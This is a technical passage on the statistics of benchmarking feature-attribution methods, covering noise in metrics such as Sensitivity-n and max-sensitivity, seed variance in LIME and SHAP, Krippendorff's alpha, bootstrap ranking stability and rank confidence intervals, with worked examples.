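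A pilot can estimate both variances if it runs the metric at least twice on each input. The variance among the runs on each input, averaged over inputs, estimates $\sigma_w^2$. Subtracting $\sigma_w^2/k$ from the variance of the input means, where $k$ is the number of runs per input, gives an estimate of $\sigma_b^2$. For example, with five runs per input, a within-input variance of 0.16 and a variance of 0.072 among the input means give a between-input variance of 0.072 − 0.16/5 = 0.040.

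### Correlations from noisy draws

The formulas above apply to scores that average over draws. They don't apply to a correlation over draws, which is not an average and which noise can pull towards zero.

Take the fidelity correlation defined earlier. If the masking value is random noise, masking the same subset of features twice gives two different drops in output. Let $s^2$ be the variance of the true drops across subsets, $e^2$ the variance of the noise in one measured drop, and $m$ the number of noise draws averaged for each subset. Independent noise increases the variance of the measured drops but not, on average, their covariance with the attributions, so

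$$\rho_{\text{measured}} \approx \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + e^2/(m s^2)}}$$

If the true correlation is 0.80 and the noise variance is three times the true variance, the measured correlation is about 0.40. Averaging 12 noise draws per subset raises it to 0.72. Adding inputs doesn't raise it, and 10,000 inputs would only give a very precise estimate of 0.40. Using few subsets adds a smaller bias. For normally distributed values with a true correlation of 0.50, ten subsets give about 0.48 on average.

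Noise from masking shrinks every method's correlation on an input by the same factor, which makes differences between methods harder to detect. Noise in the attributions lowers the scores of random methods such as LIME but not those of deterministic ones such as the gradient method, so it can change the ranking. LIME's lower score is correct for users who run it once per input, but too low for users who average many runs.

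### Sensitivity-n on large images

Sensitivity-n is a correlation of this kind, computed over random subsets of $n$ pixels. Here $n$ is the subset size, not the number of inputs. In 2022, Gevaert and colleagues tested how noisy it is by computing it 100 times on each of 256 images, with 100 random subsets per score. They did the same for their own variant, Seg-Sensitivity-n, which divides the image into segments of neighbouring pixels and masks random sets of segments.

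The comparison used two measures of noise. The signal-to-noise ratio is the squared mean of an image's 100 scores divided by their variance. The noise fraction is the within-image variance divided by the total variance of all scores. On three datasets of large images (224 by 224 pixels), Sensitivity-n was much noisier than the segment version by both measures. On five datasets of small images, the segment version still had the better signal-to-noise ratio, but by a smaller margin.

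Gevaert and colleagues attribute the extra noise to the larger number of possible subsets. That can't be the whole reason, because the random error of a correlation $\rho$ is roughly $(1-\rho^2)/\sqrt{k}$, which depends mainly on $k$, the number of subsets the metric draws. With 100 subsets, a true correlation of 0.50 has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 44, while one of 0.10 has a ratio of about 1. Sensitivity-n may be noisy on large images because its correlations there are weak. Yeh and colleagues point out that removing scattered pixels destroys little information when their neighbours remain, and removing whole segments avoids this problem.

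The segment version is more precise, but it averages attributions over each segment, so it cannot show whether a method identifies the right pixels within a segment.

### Max-sensitivity grows with the number of draws

Max-sensitivity is a robustness metric, for which lower scores are better. Yeh and colleagues define it as the largest change in the attribution $\Phi$ when the input moves by at most $r$:

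$$\text{SENS}_{\max} = \max_{\|y-x\|\le r} \big\|\Phi(f,y) - \Phi(f,x)\big\|$$

In practice, software tries $k$ random perturbations and reports the largest change among them. An extra perturbation can raise that maximum but cannot lower it, so the expected score rises with $k$ unless every perturbation has the same effect. The score also underestimates the true maximum, since a few random perturbations of a large image are unlikely to include the worst one.

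The choice of $k$ can even reverse a ranking. Suppose the changes in method A's attributions are normally distributed with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and those in method B's have a mean of 0.34 and a standard deviation of 0.03. The expected maxima are:

| Draws per input | Method A | Method B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.377 | 0.386 | A |
| 50 | 0.412 | 0.407 | B |
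| 200 | 0.437 | 0.422 | B |

All three values of $k$ are in use. The default is 10 in Captum, a software library of attribution methods and metrics, and 200 in Quantus. Gevaert and colleagues used 50. Captum also adds uniform noise by default, while Quantus adds Gaussian noise. Default scores from the two libraries are therefore not comparable.

A larger $k$ raises the score on every input, so averaging over more inputs doesn't remove the effect. A comparison should use the same $k$ and the same perturbations for all methods, and report both. Computing the ranking at two values of $k$ shows whether it depends on $k$. The average change over draws is a steadier alternative because its expected value doesn't depend on $k$, but it is less informative about the worst case.

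### Seed noise in LIME and SHAP

Three studies from 2026 measured how much attributions vary when researchers rerun a method on the same model and input. Their results for SHAP differ widely, apparently because the studies varied different parts of the method.

SHAP fills in missing features with values from a set of background rows, usually taken from the training data. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) drew a new set of 100 background rows for each of five runs. In one example, a model refused a loan with high confidence, and two runs shared none of their top three features. Summarising the background data by clustering made the runs more alike, but the attributions could differ sharply from those based on the full training data, so agreement between runs does not guarantee that the attributions are correct.

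Conti and colleagues used the same background data for SHAP and LIME in their 50 runs per table row. On two of their four datasets, SHAP's attributions were nearly identical across runs.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) compared three runs of KernelSHAP and five of LIME on a random forest's income predictions for 120 people. Each KernelSHAP run used a different seed, which changed the groups of features it sampled. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME. Age's share of the total attribution varied about five times as much between LIME runs as between KernelSHAP runs. But KernelSHAP used up to 60,000 model evaluations (1,500 groups of features, each against 40 background rows), while LIME used 5,000. If noise falls with the square root of the number of evaluations, this difference alone would make LIME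 about 3.5 times as noisy.

Patel replaced exact ages with age bands in six different ways and compared the resulting change in the age attribution with this seed noise, the change from a rerun alone. KernelSHAP's change exceeded its seed noise in all six cases, but LIME's did so in only two. Without this comparison, all six LIME changes could have been mistaken for effects of the age bands.

### Counting repeats as inputs

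Fifty runs on each of 50 inputs produce 2,500 scores, but only 50 independent inputs. Suppose a researcher compares two methods in this way, and their paired differences have the variances used earlier, 0.04 between inputs and 0.16 within. The correct standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04}{50} + \frac{0.16}{2500}} = 0.029$$

Treating all 2,500 differences as independent gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.20/2500} = 0.009$. If the observed mean difference is 0.02, the correct p-value is 0.50, but the naive calculation gives 0.025, which is low enough to call one method better. If the two methods were equally good, the naive test would give a significant result 55% of the time instead of 5%.

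The general formula uses the correlation between two scores on the same input, $\rho = \sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2)$, which is 0.2 here. The naive standard error is too small by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

or 3.3 for 50 repeats. The error gets worse with every repeat, since the naive standard error keeps falling towards zero while the correct one levels off at $\sigma_b/\sqrt{n}$. In the coding tests of Zhou and colleagues, five runs per problem were enough to make naive intervals about half as wide as they should have been. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their 16-model leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

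Comparing runs in pairs creates the same problem. Hwang and colleagues note that five runs on one input give ten pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each run appears in four of them.

The simplest remedy is to average the repeats on each input and analyse the $n$ averages. Conti and colleagues likewise based their confidence intervals on 50 inputs, not 2,500 runs. For medians and other statistics without a simple standard error, Patel used a cluster bootstrap:

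1. Draw $n$ inputs at random from the original $n$, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep every repeat, from every method, that belongs to each drawn input.
3. Recalculate the statistic.
4. Do this many times (2,000 in Patel's study) and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

If the inputs themselves come in groups, step 1 should draw whole groups.

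These intervals describe how a result would vary with new inputs. If only the existing inputs matter, as when a hospital wants to explain 50 particular decisions, the between-input term drops out and the standard error in the example is $\sqrt{0.16/2500} = 0.008$. The margin that Petsiuk and colleagues reported for RISE also excludes variation between inputs.

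## Whether a metric ranks methods the same way on each input

A metric with no random draws can still rank two methods differently on different inputs, as deletion did with methods A and B in the illustrative table of four inputs. Per-input agreement is how consistently a metric ranks the methods across inputs. It determines how well an overall ranking predicts the best method for a new image or loan application.

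Researchers usually measure per-input agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha. When alpha is low, the ranking of attribution methods on a single new input can't be trusted. The ranking by average over a large sample set still can be, though several researchers have concluded from low values that rankings can't be trusted.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha comes from research in which several people label the same material and someone needs to know how far they agree. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied it to explainability metrics by treating each input as a rater who ranks the methods. The definition is

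$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

When there are no ties, the two terms are as follows:

- $D_o$, the observed disagreement, is the average squared difference between the ranks that two different inputs give to the same method.
- $D_e$, the expected disagreement, is the average squared difference between any two ranks in the pooled list, whichever methods they belong to.

An alpha of 1 means the metric ranks the methods in the same order on every input. An alpha of 0 means the rankings agree no more than by chance, and a negative alpha means they disagree systematically.

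In the illustrative table, the deletion ranks over the four inputs are 1, 2, 1, 2 for A and 2, 1, 2, 1 for B, while the random attributions always rank third. A's rank differs by one place in four of the six pairs of inputs, so its average squared difference is 0.667. B has the same value and the random attributions have zero, so $D_o$, the mean of the three, is 0.444. For the 12 pooled ranks, $D_e$ is 1.455. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.444/1.455, or 0.69.

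The correlation scores in that table give the same ranks on every input, and therefore the same alpha, but B has the better mean instead of A. Alpha depends only on ranks, so it can't show which method has the better mean.

### Two methods and many inputs

With two methods, alpha depends only on the win rate. Suppose A wins on a share $p$ of a large number of inputs. Two inputs drawn at random disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and a disagreement moves each method by one rank, so $D_o = 2p(1-p)$. Half of the pooled ranks are 1 and half are 2, so $D_e = 1/2$. This gives

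$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{2p(1-p)}{1/2} = 1 - 4p(1-p) = (2p-1)^2$$

If A's win rate is 60%, alpha is only 0.04. But with 1,000 independent inputs, the chance that A doesn't win on most of them is less than one in a billion.

| A's true win rate | Alpha | Chance that A wins on most of 100 inputs | Chance that A wins on most of 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.01 | 82% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 0.04 | 97% | over 99.9% |
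| 70% | 0.16 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 0.36 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 0.64 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

More inputs make the majority order more certain, but they don't raise alpha. They only make the estimate of alpha more precise.

According to Tomsett and colleagues, researchers often consider agreement unreliable when alpha is below 0.65. With two methods, an alpha of 0.65 corresponds to a win rate of about 90%. Social scientists commonly require 0.80, which corresponds to about 95%. These thresholds make sense when each person's labels go straight into the data, because every rater has to be dependable, but a comparison that averages over hundreds of inputs doesn't depend on any single input.

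With three or more methods, there is no single win rate. In that case, when the number of inputs is large, alpha equals the average rank correlation between the metric's rankings of the methods on two different inputs.

### Alpha on 10,000 small photographs

Tomsett and colleagues trained a convolutional network to 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They scored attributions from four methods on all 10,000 test images. The methods were the gradient method, gradient times input, DeepSHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes relevance back through the network layer by layer. They added an edge detector as a reference method because its output looks like an attribution but doesn't depend on the model.

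They used AOPC in both MoRF and LeRF order, removing up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels. For a third metric, they removed one pixel at a time and correlated the drop in output with that pixel's attribution, using the same 100 randomly chosen pixels for every image. They replaced removed pixels with either the dataset mean or a random colour.

The 95% confidence intervals for the mean AOPC scores were so narrow that they were barely visible on the plots, although scores varied widely from image to image. The table gives the alpha values, with 100 pixels removed for AOPC.

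| Metric | Masking value | Alpha with edge detector | Alpha without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, MoRF | dataset mean | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| AOPC, MoRF | random colour | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, LeRF | dataset mean | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| AOPC, LeRF | random colour | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | dataset mean | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Single-pixel correlation | random colour | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The 0.48 in the first row was the highest alpha in the study. Removing fewer pixels gave lower values, down to 0.29 for the same metric at 20 pixels. The alphas were precise, with 99.9% confidence intervals no more than about 0.04 wide, so a larger test set would not have raised them.

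Some of the disagreement between images is probably noise. The single-pixel correlations averaged close to zero, and a correlation over 100 pixels has a random error of about 0.10, so much of the ranking on any one image may be due to chance. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that random colours lowered alpha in MoRF order for a similar reason, but they could not explain why random colours raised it in LeRF order.

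### How a reference method can inflate alpha

Adding the edge detector raised the highest alpha from 0.37 to 0.48 because, in MoRF order, the detector ranked low on most images. Any method that always ranks in the same place raises alpha, whether first or last.

The illustrative table shows an extreme case. A and B each score better on two of the four inputs, so the metric can't separate them, and their alpha without the random attributions is −0.17. Adding the random attributions raises alpha to 0.69, above the usual threshold, but only because both methods beat them. With the same pattern over many inputs, alpha would rise from 0 to 0.75.

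The 2026 study of uncertainty attributions by Schiller and colleagues shows how groups of methods can do the same. They measured "ranking consistency", the average rank correlation between the method rankings on two inputs, which equals alpha when there are many inputs. Their deletion-style metric scored 0.845 on the wine quality table but only 0.261 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

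For the wine data, the researchers combined five attribution methods with two ways of estimating uncertainty, making ten methods. Mean scores were between 0.89 and 0.95 with one way of estimating uncertainty and between 1.12 and 1.22 with the other, where lower is better. If every method in the first group beat every method in the second on each input, and the order within each group were random, the consistency would be 0.76. The five attribution methods also included SHAP and LIME, which the researchers chose for this dataset because they expected both to do badly. A consistency of 0.845 is therefore compatible with an almost arbitrary order among the best methods.

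The two groups had equally distinct mean scores on MNIST, so grouping doesn't explain the low value there. Scores on MNIST varied much more between inputs, with a standard deviation larger than the mean. The consistency of other metrics also differed sharply between the datasets. A metric that checks whether a feature rises in the attribution after being disturbed had a consistency of 0.618 on the wine data and 0.025 on MNIST.

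A comparison should therefore report alpha without reference methods, and ideally also for the few leading methods alone.

### Other datasets and metrics

Gevaert and colleagues (2022) extended the CIFAR-10 analysis to 14 methods and eight image datasets, with 256 correctly classified images from each. Most metrics had fairly low alphas. Alphas were generally highest on the two datasets of small greyscale images, but they did not fall steadily as images got larger. Insertion had low alphas on almost every dataset. On large images, the segment version of Sensitivity-n had a higher alpha than the pixel version, which is consistent with the segment version's lower noise.

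No metric had the highest alpha in every case, and Gevaert and colleagues concluded that claims about a whole dataset need a statistical test. Such a test can detect a difference between two methods even when alpha is low. DeepSHAP's win rates of 60% to 80% over DeepLIFT on ImageNet correspond to alphas of 0.04 to 0.36, far below 0.65, but on 256 images a sign test for even a 60% win rate gives a p-value of about 0.001.

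In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), Fresz, Loercher and Huber found much higher alpha values with a metric that doesn't use masking. They arranged four photographs in a two-by-two mosaic, two from a target class and two from other classes. Their precision metric is the share of positive attribution that falls on the two target photographs. The table shows the metric's alpha for eight methods and two networks.

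| Mosaics | ResNet50 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and sports cars (200 mosaics) | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| All ImageNet classes (10,000 mosaics) | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Two similar breeds of mountain dog (200 mosaics) | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Alpha was high when the network could easily tell the classes apart and low when it could not. If the network barely distinguishes the two breeds, a correct attribution need not favour either half of the mosaic, and the order of the methods becomes largely arbitrary. Gevaert and colleagues also found their highest alphas with a location metric, which measures how much the top-ranked pixels overlap with a patch pasted into the image to change the prediction.

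A metric can have a high alpha without being useful. Fresz and colleagues also calculated sensitivity, the share of the attribution on the target photographs that is positive. On the mountain dogs, its alpha for ResNet50 was 0.98 across the four methods that can give negative values, although the methods did poorly there overall. The alpha is probably high because some methods produce hardly any negative values. A method with only positive values gets the maximum sensitivity of 1 wherever it puts them, so the metric ranks methods consistently by a property that has little to do with finding the right photographs. Selecting metrics by their alpha, as Gevaert and colleagues recommend, therefore risks choosing metrics like this one.

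### Raising alpha by retraining the model

Low alphas might be partly the model's fault, because it may react erratically to masked images that don't resemble its training data. In *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023), Gomez and Mouchère tried three changes to the training of a ResNet-50 network, alone and in combination:

- adding masked images like those the metrics create
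- adding adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to mislead the network
- using focal loss, a training objective that gives less weight to easy images and makes the network less overconfident.

They ranked 12 methods with eight metrics on 100 to 200 images from each of five datasets. All three changes together raised alpha by an average of 0.08, the best result for the full set of methods. Adversarial images alone lowered it by 0.01.

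The averages obscure large differences between metrics. On photographs of cars, training with masked images and focal loss raised alpha from 0.07 to 0.36 for a metric that hides the highlighted regions, but lowered it from 0.61 to 0.50 for a metric that hides everything else.

Retraining also changes the model under study. On a dataset of bird photographs, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.0% with all three changes. Users can't tell from a more consistent ranking on the retrained network which method best explains the original one.

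### Image class and model confidence

Low alpha can also arise when different kinds of input favour different methods. All metric scores in the CIFAR-10 study depended on the image class. Frog images, for example, generally had better AOPC scores in MoRF order and worse ones in LeRF order than other classes.

The results also depended on the network's confidence. When AOPC removed the pixels with the most negative attributions first (LeRF order), gradient times input and DeepSHAP did worse than random orderings. On the 1,600 images that the network classified with a confidence of 0.8 or less, however, both methods did better than random. Removing evidence against a class should raise the output, but the output can hardly rise when it is already close to 1. The network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the test images.

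Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) found similar class effects with two types of network on four time-series datasets in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*. Their metric was the average gap between the output under LeRF removal and the output under MoRF removal. It often worked well for some classes and poorly for others, and the masking values that worked best overall often produced the largest differences between classes. They suggest that a network can learn to associate a masking value, such as zero, with one class, so that setting important features to zero strengthens a prediction of that class instead of weakening it.

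They suggest subtracting a penalty for differences between classes from the mean score. With two classes, the penalty is half the gap between the class means. If a method scores 1 on one class and 0 on the other, and the classes are equally common, its mean is 0.5 and its adjusted score is 0. If 90% of the inputs came from the first class, the mean would be 0.9, even though the method's score on each class would be the same.

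Rankings that depend on an input's class can look random when the classes are pooled. Suppose A wins on 90% of inputs from one class and on 30% from another, and the classes are equally common. The overall win rate is 60% and alpha is 0.04, but within the classes alpha is 0.64 and 0.16. Always choosing A picks the better method 60% of the time, while choosing A for the first class and B for the second does so 80% of the time. Reporting win rates by predicted class would reveal this pattern, and because the predicted class is known for every new input, it can be used to choose the method.

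### Whether a low alpha makes a ranking untrustworthy

Tomsett and colleagues concluded that rankings of attribution methods "can be untrustworthy". Gomez and Mouchère wrote that inconsistent rankings make benchmarking "nearly impossible" under standard training.

Low alpha is a problem when choosing a method for a single new input. If A has a 60% win rate and nothing else is known about the input, choosing A will be wrong 40% of the time, however many inputs the comparison used.

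The average over many inputs is different, because disagreements between individual inputs largely cancel out. When alpha is positive, a standard formula from psychological testing gives the reliability of the methods' mean ranks over $n$ independent inputs:

$$R_n = \frac{n\alpha}{1+(n-1)\alpha}$$

The reliability $R_n$ is the share of the variance in mean ranks over $n$ inputs that comes from lasting differences between the methods. It is also roughly the correlation to expect between the mean ranks from two separate sets of $n$ inputs. A comparison needs more inputs when alpha is low. Reaching a reliability of 0.95 takes 33 inputs when alpha is 0.37 and 456 when it is 0.04, the lowest value in the CIFAR-10 table. The CIFAR-10 study had plenty, since its 10,000 images give a reliability of 0.998 even at that lowest alpha.

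The formula describes the order as a whole, so two closely matched methods can remain tied even when $R_n$ is high. AOPC in MoRF order, with the dataset mean as the masking value, could not separate the gradient method from deep Taylor decomposition even on 10,000 images. The formula also applies to mean ranks, not mean scores. A few extreme inputs can dominate a mean score, as Schiller and colleagues found with one of their robustness metrics.

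The overall ranking on CIFAR-10 changed with the masking value and reversed between MoRF and LeRF order, which is a better reason for caution. Testing more images would not resolve either conflict.

Gomez and Mouchère's figures show that alpha is a poor guide to how many inputs a comparison needs. They counted the images on which each method ranked first and used the counts to estimate the share of their images needed to keep the same method in first place with 95% probability. The table shows the effect of training with masked images and focal loss.

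| Methods compared | Change in alpha | Share of images needed before | Share needed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four related to Grad-CAM | +0.02 | 47% | 29% |
| Four based on gradients | +0.00 | 26% | 23% |
| Four that perturb the input | +0.11 | 70% | 76% |
| One from each group | +0.12 | 81% | 76% |

The largest reduction in the number of images needed came with almost no change in alpha, and the methods that perturb the input needed more images after alpha rose by 0.11. Alpha depends on the order of all the methods, but whether the same method stays first depends mainly on its lead over the runner-up. The paired differences between the leading methods are therefore a better basis than alpha for choosing the number of inputs.

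When attributions will support individual decisions and alpha is low, it may be better to choose a method for each input than to fix one in advance. Deletion and similar metrics need no labels, so a user can run several methods on each new input and compare their scores. This multiplies the computation, and a metric that uses random draws needs enough of them to give a precise score on that one input.

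## Checking that a ranking holds on a new sample set

Scoring ten methods on 200 images gives one ranking, and scoring them on another 200 images from the same source would give a second. Ranking stability is the degree to which such rankings agree. The methods are ranked by their average score across the images, so ranking stability can be high even when Krippendorff's alpha is low. Most researchers have only one sample set, so they estimate ranking stability by splitting or resampling that set.

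Some parts of a ranking are usually more stable than others. A method whose score is far from its neighbours' scores keeps its rank on almost any sample set, while two methods with close scores often swap. The check should therefore report each pair of methods separately.

### The procedure

The check starts from the table of scores that a comparison produces, with one row per evaluation input and one column per method.

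1. Fix the methods, the metric, its settings and the rule for ranking (mean score or mean rank). Only the inputs should change from one set to the next.
2. Keep each row whole, so that every method is always scored on the same inputs.
3. Form new sample sets. With plenty of inputs, cut the table into disjoint sets, each as large as the set whose ranking is in question. Otherwise use the bootstrap: draw $n$ rows at random from the $n$ available, with replacement, and repeat this at least 1,000 times. If inputs come in groups, draw whole groups.
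4. Rank the methods on every set.
5. Report the share of sets that preserve each pairwise order, the share in which the winner stays first, the average Kendall's tau and an interval for each method's rank.

Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings of $M$ methods agree. With $C$ pairs of methods in the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs in opposite orders,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{M(M-1)/2}$$

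Like other rank correlations, it runs from 1 to −1.

*Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (2019), written for competitions between algorithms, describes summarising the bootstrap rankings by the distribution of each algorithm's rank or by the correlation between each bootstrap ranking and the full-data ranking. The first is more useful for choosing a method, because it shows which ranks are uncertain.

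Step 2 preserves the benefit of pairing. In the earlier pairing example (standard deviations of 0.25, correlation of 0.68), if the two methods' true means differ by 0.02, a set of 100 shared inputs will rank them in the wrong order 16% of the time. With a separate set of 100 inputs for each method, this rises to 29%.

Disjoint sets are the more direct test, but they use up inputs quickly. A collection of 10,000 images gives only 100 disjoint sets of 100, so a measured swap rate of 16% would have a standard error of almost four percentage points.

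### A worked example

Suppose methods A, B and C have true mean scores of 0.42, 0.40 and 0.30, where higher is better. The paired differences between any two of them have a standard deviation of 0.20.

With 100 inputs, the mean difference between A and B has a standard error of $0.20/\sqrt{100} = 0.02$. The true gap is also 0.02, or one standard error, so B comes out ahead in about 16% of sample sets. Two independent sets disagree about A and B when exactly one of them has the wrong order, which happens with probability

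$$2 \times 0.159 \times 0.841 = 0.27$$

C is five standard errors behind B and almost always ranks third. The table shows how these figures change with the size of the sample set.

| Inputs per set | A and B in the wrong order | Two sets disagree on A and B | Average tau between two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 27% | 0.82 |
| 200 | 8% | 14% | 0.90 |
| 400 | 2% | 4% | 0.97 |
| 800 | 0.2% | 0.5% | over 0.99 |

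A single correlation can hide a change in which method ranks first. With three methods, swapping the top two, A and B, lowers tau from 1 to 0.33. If seven much weaker methods that always keep their places are added, the same swap lowers tau only to 0.96, because it affects one pair out of 45. The average tau between two sets of 100 inputs then rises from 0.82 to 0.99, although the top-ranked method would still differ between the two sets 27% of the time.

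*Touchstone Benchmark* (2024) found the same pattern in medical imaging. It ranked algorithms that outline organs in medical scans and drew 1,000 bootstrap samples from each test set. Ranks changed less on a dataset of 743 cases than on that dataset's official test set of 59, and least on a dataset of 5,160. The best and worst algorithms mostly kept their places, while those in the middle moved more. One likely reason is that a method at either end has neighbours on only one side. The ends of a ranking can still be unstable, as in the example above, where only the order at the top is uncertain.

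### How the check can mislead

A researcher with 200 inputs can split them into two random halves and compare the rankings, but this understates the stability of the full ranking because each half has only 100 inputs. In the worked example, two such halves rank A and B in different orders 27% of the time, while two new sets of 200 would do so only 14% of the time.

Overlapping subsets make a ranking look more stable than it is. Any two subsets of 90 inputs drawn without replacement from the same 100 share at least 80. When method A leads method B by 0.02 on the 100 inputs, only about 0.1% of these subsets reverse the order, compared with 16% of bootstrap resamples.

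A less obvious problem with bootstrap resamples is that they centre on the observed result instead of the true one. Suppose A and B are equally good and A happens to lead on the available inputs. Half of all new sample sets would put B first, but across such comparisons an average of 75% of bootstrap resamples agree with the observed order, and in one comparison out of ten more than 95% do. High bootstrap agreement can therefore come from luck in the original set.

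For a single pair of methods, the share of bootstrap resamples that reverse the observed order is approximately the one-sided p-value of the paired test. If 95% of resamples keep the observed order, the two-sided p-value is therefore about 0.10, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The bootstrap is more useful for questions that involve several methods at once, such as how often the top-ranked method stays first.

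Drawing $n/2$ rows per resample instead of $n$ makes the check more realistic, because the extra spread approximates the difference between two separate sets of $n$ inputs. When the observed gap is one standard error, agreement falls from 84% to 76%. Without other evidence about the true gap, 76% is also the chance that a new set of $n$ inputs would give the same order. However, the resamples still centre on the observed result, so the average agreement for two equally good methods is still about 70%.

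A shared selection rule can make biased sets agree with one another. Imagine a model with 70% accuracy. On inputs it classifies correctly, A beats B by 0.04, but on misclassified inputs A loses by 0.12. The average over all inputs is

$$0.7 \times 0.04 - 0.3 \times 0.12 = -0.008$$

so B is better overall. If a researcher uses only correctly classified inputs, as Gevaert and colleagues did, sets of 400 will almost always put A first. Their agreement is genuine, but it applies only to correctly classified inputs. Drawing every set from a single class causes the same problem when the methods' order depends on class. The researcher should either sample from the whole population of interest or limit the conclusion to the selected part.

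A metric that uses the same random masks for every input can also create false agreement between sample sets, because any advantage those masks give a method appears in every set. Each input should have its own masks, and every method should be tested with them.

Resampling inputs also can't show how much a ranking depends on the metric's settings, because step 1 keeps them constant. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026) studies metrics that compare an attribution with a region marked as correct. It lists several choices that can affect the result, including whether the reference is the object's full area, its outline, a box or a point, and whether the metric first converts the attribution into a binary map. A ranking that stays the same on every sample set could still change with one of these choices.

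### Intervals for each method's rank

A rank interval gives the ranks a method could plausibly have if the sample set were infinitely large. The simplest version takes the middle 95% of a method's ranks over the bootstrap resamples, but it is unreliable when methods are tied or nearly tied.

In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2024) developed a better version for ranking a model's features by average importance. Their table has one row per data point and one column per feature. To compare attribution methods, the procedure below uses the same layout but replaces features with methods and importance values with metric scores. Rank 1 is the best.

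1. For every ordered pair of methods, run a one-sided paired t-test of whether the first has the higher true mean. With $M$ methods, this takes $M(M-1)$ tests.
2. Apply Holm's correction across all the tests.
3. Count the significant results for each method $j$:

$$\text{best possible rank} = 1 + \#\{\text{methods significantly better than } j\}$$

$$\text{worst possible rank} = M - \#\{\text{methods significantly worse than } j\}$$

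At the 95% level, the probability that every interval contains its true rank is at least 95%. An interval can be wrong only if at least one significant result is wrong, and Holm's correction limits the probability of that to 5%.

Intervals with this joint guarantee are called simultaneous. A marginal interval's 95% guarantee holds only for a single method chosen before seeing the results. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) notes that simultaneous intervals stay valid whichever models someone selects afterwards, although they are usually wider than marginal ones. They are the right choice for picking the top-ranked method and reporting its interval.

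Suppose that in the worked example, 100 inputs give observed means of 0.42, 0.40 and 0.30 for A, B and C. A and B are both significantly better than C, but they do not differ significantly from each other. The rank interval is therefore 1 to 2 for both A and B, and 3 to 3 for C.

With the same means on 400 inputs, the one-sided p-value for A over B is 0.023. Holm's threshold at that step is 0.05/4, or 0.0125, so A and B remain tied. With a two-sided test for each pair, the p-value would be 0.046, just below the threshold of 0.05, so A would rank first. Neuhof and Benjamini used one-sided tests but expect the two-sided version to work well for approximately normal data.

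This result is consistent with the 2% swap rate at 400 inputs, because that rate assumes the true means are known. Someone who has only the scores must also rule out a true gap of zero, and even two-sided tests would do this on only about half of all sets of 400 inputs. Separating A from B with 80% power takes 785 inputs with two-sided tests and about 950 with one-sided tests.

The intervals also give a shortlist of methods that could be the best, namely those whose interval includes rank 1. With simultaneous 95% intervals, the shortlist contains the truly best method with at least 95% probability. Here it contains A and B, and a researcher could choose whichever takes less compute.

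Neuhof and Benjamini illustrated the problem with a model that predicts bicycle rentals from seven features. They drew 1,000 independent samples of 50 rows and ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP values. The same order of all seven features appeared in 69.4% of samples. In another 29.1%, the only difference was that the month and working-day features swapped places. In one sample of 50 rows, two features were significantly more important than the working-day feature and two were significantly less important, so the interval for its rank ran from 3 to 5.

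The same researchers, Neuhof and Benjamini, extended the approach in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) to machine learning models scored on the same data, a setting closer to a comparison of attribution methods. They used marginal intervals for each task. In simulations with tied models, their intervals covered the true ranks 98% of the time on average, compared with 66% for bootstrap intervals. Without ties, the bootstrap intervals also reached 98%.

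Bootstrap intervals for ranks are unreliable when methods are tied, because a tied method has several true ranks. If ten methods are exactly tied, every rank from 1 to 10 is correct for each of them, and an interval has to include all ten ranks. A method that came first by luck will rarely fall to tenth place in the resamples, so its bootstrap interval will usually be too short.

The test-based intervals tend to be too wide instead. In most of the 2024 simulations, their simultaneous coverage was almost 100% when the target was 90%. Replacing Holm's correction with Min-P, which uses resampling to account for correlations between the tests, can narrow the intervals somewhat but takes more computation.

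The intervals can also fail when a few extreme values dominate the averages. In one simulation with 30 features, all the Holm intervals were correct in only 8% of samples of 100 data points and 1% of samples of 3,000. Min-P did better, but its coverage also fell, from 63% to 14%. Neuhof and Benjamini recommend replacing the t-test with a robust test in such cases. However, a robust test can favour the method with the worse mean, as in the earlier Wilcoxon example.

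All these intervals are valid only if the researcher calculates them once, on a sample set of fixed size. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) notes that people often check a leaderboard repeatedly as results arrive, which makes such intervals invalid, and constructs intervals that stay valid however often they are checked. Researchers who want to add inputs until a winner emerges should use intervals of this second kind or set the number of inputs in advance.

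### Critical difference diagrams and DocXEval

A critical difference diagram places methods along a line by average rank, with a bar across any group whose members do not differ significantly. It is usually based on a Friedman test, which ranks the methods in each row of a table and tests whether their average ranks differ more than chance would explain. If they do, further tests compare each pair of methods.

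A bar means that the test found no significant difference between the methods it joins, which may be because there are too few rows. Bars can overlap, so the methods do not always fall into separate groups. For example, B may share one bar with A and another with C even though A is significantly better than C.

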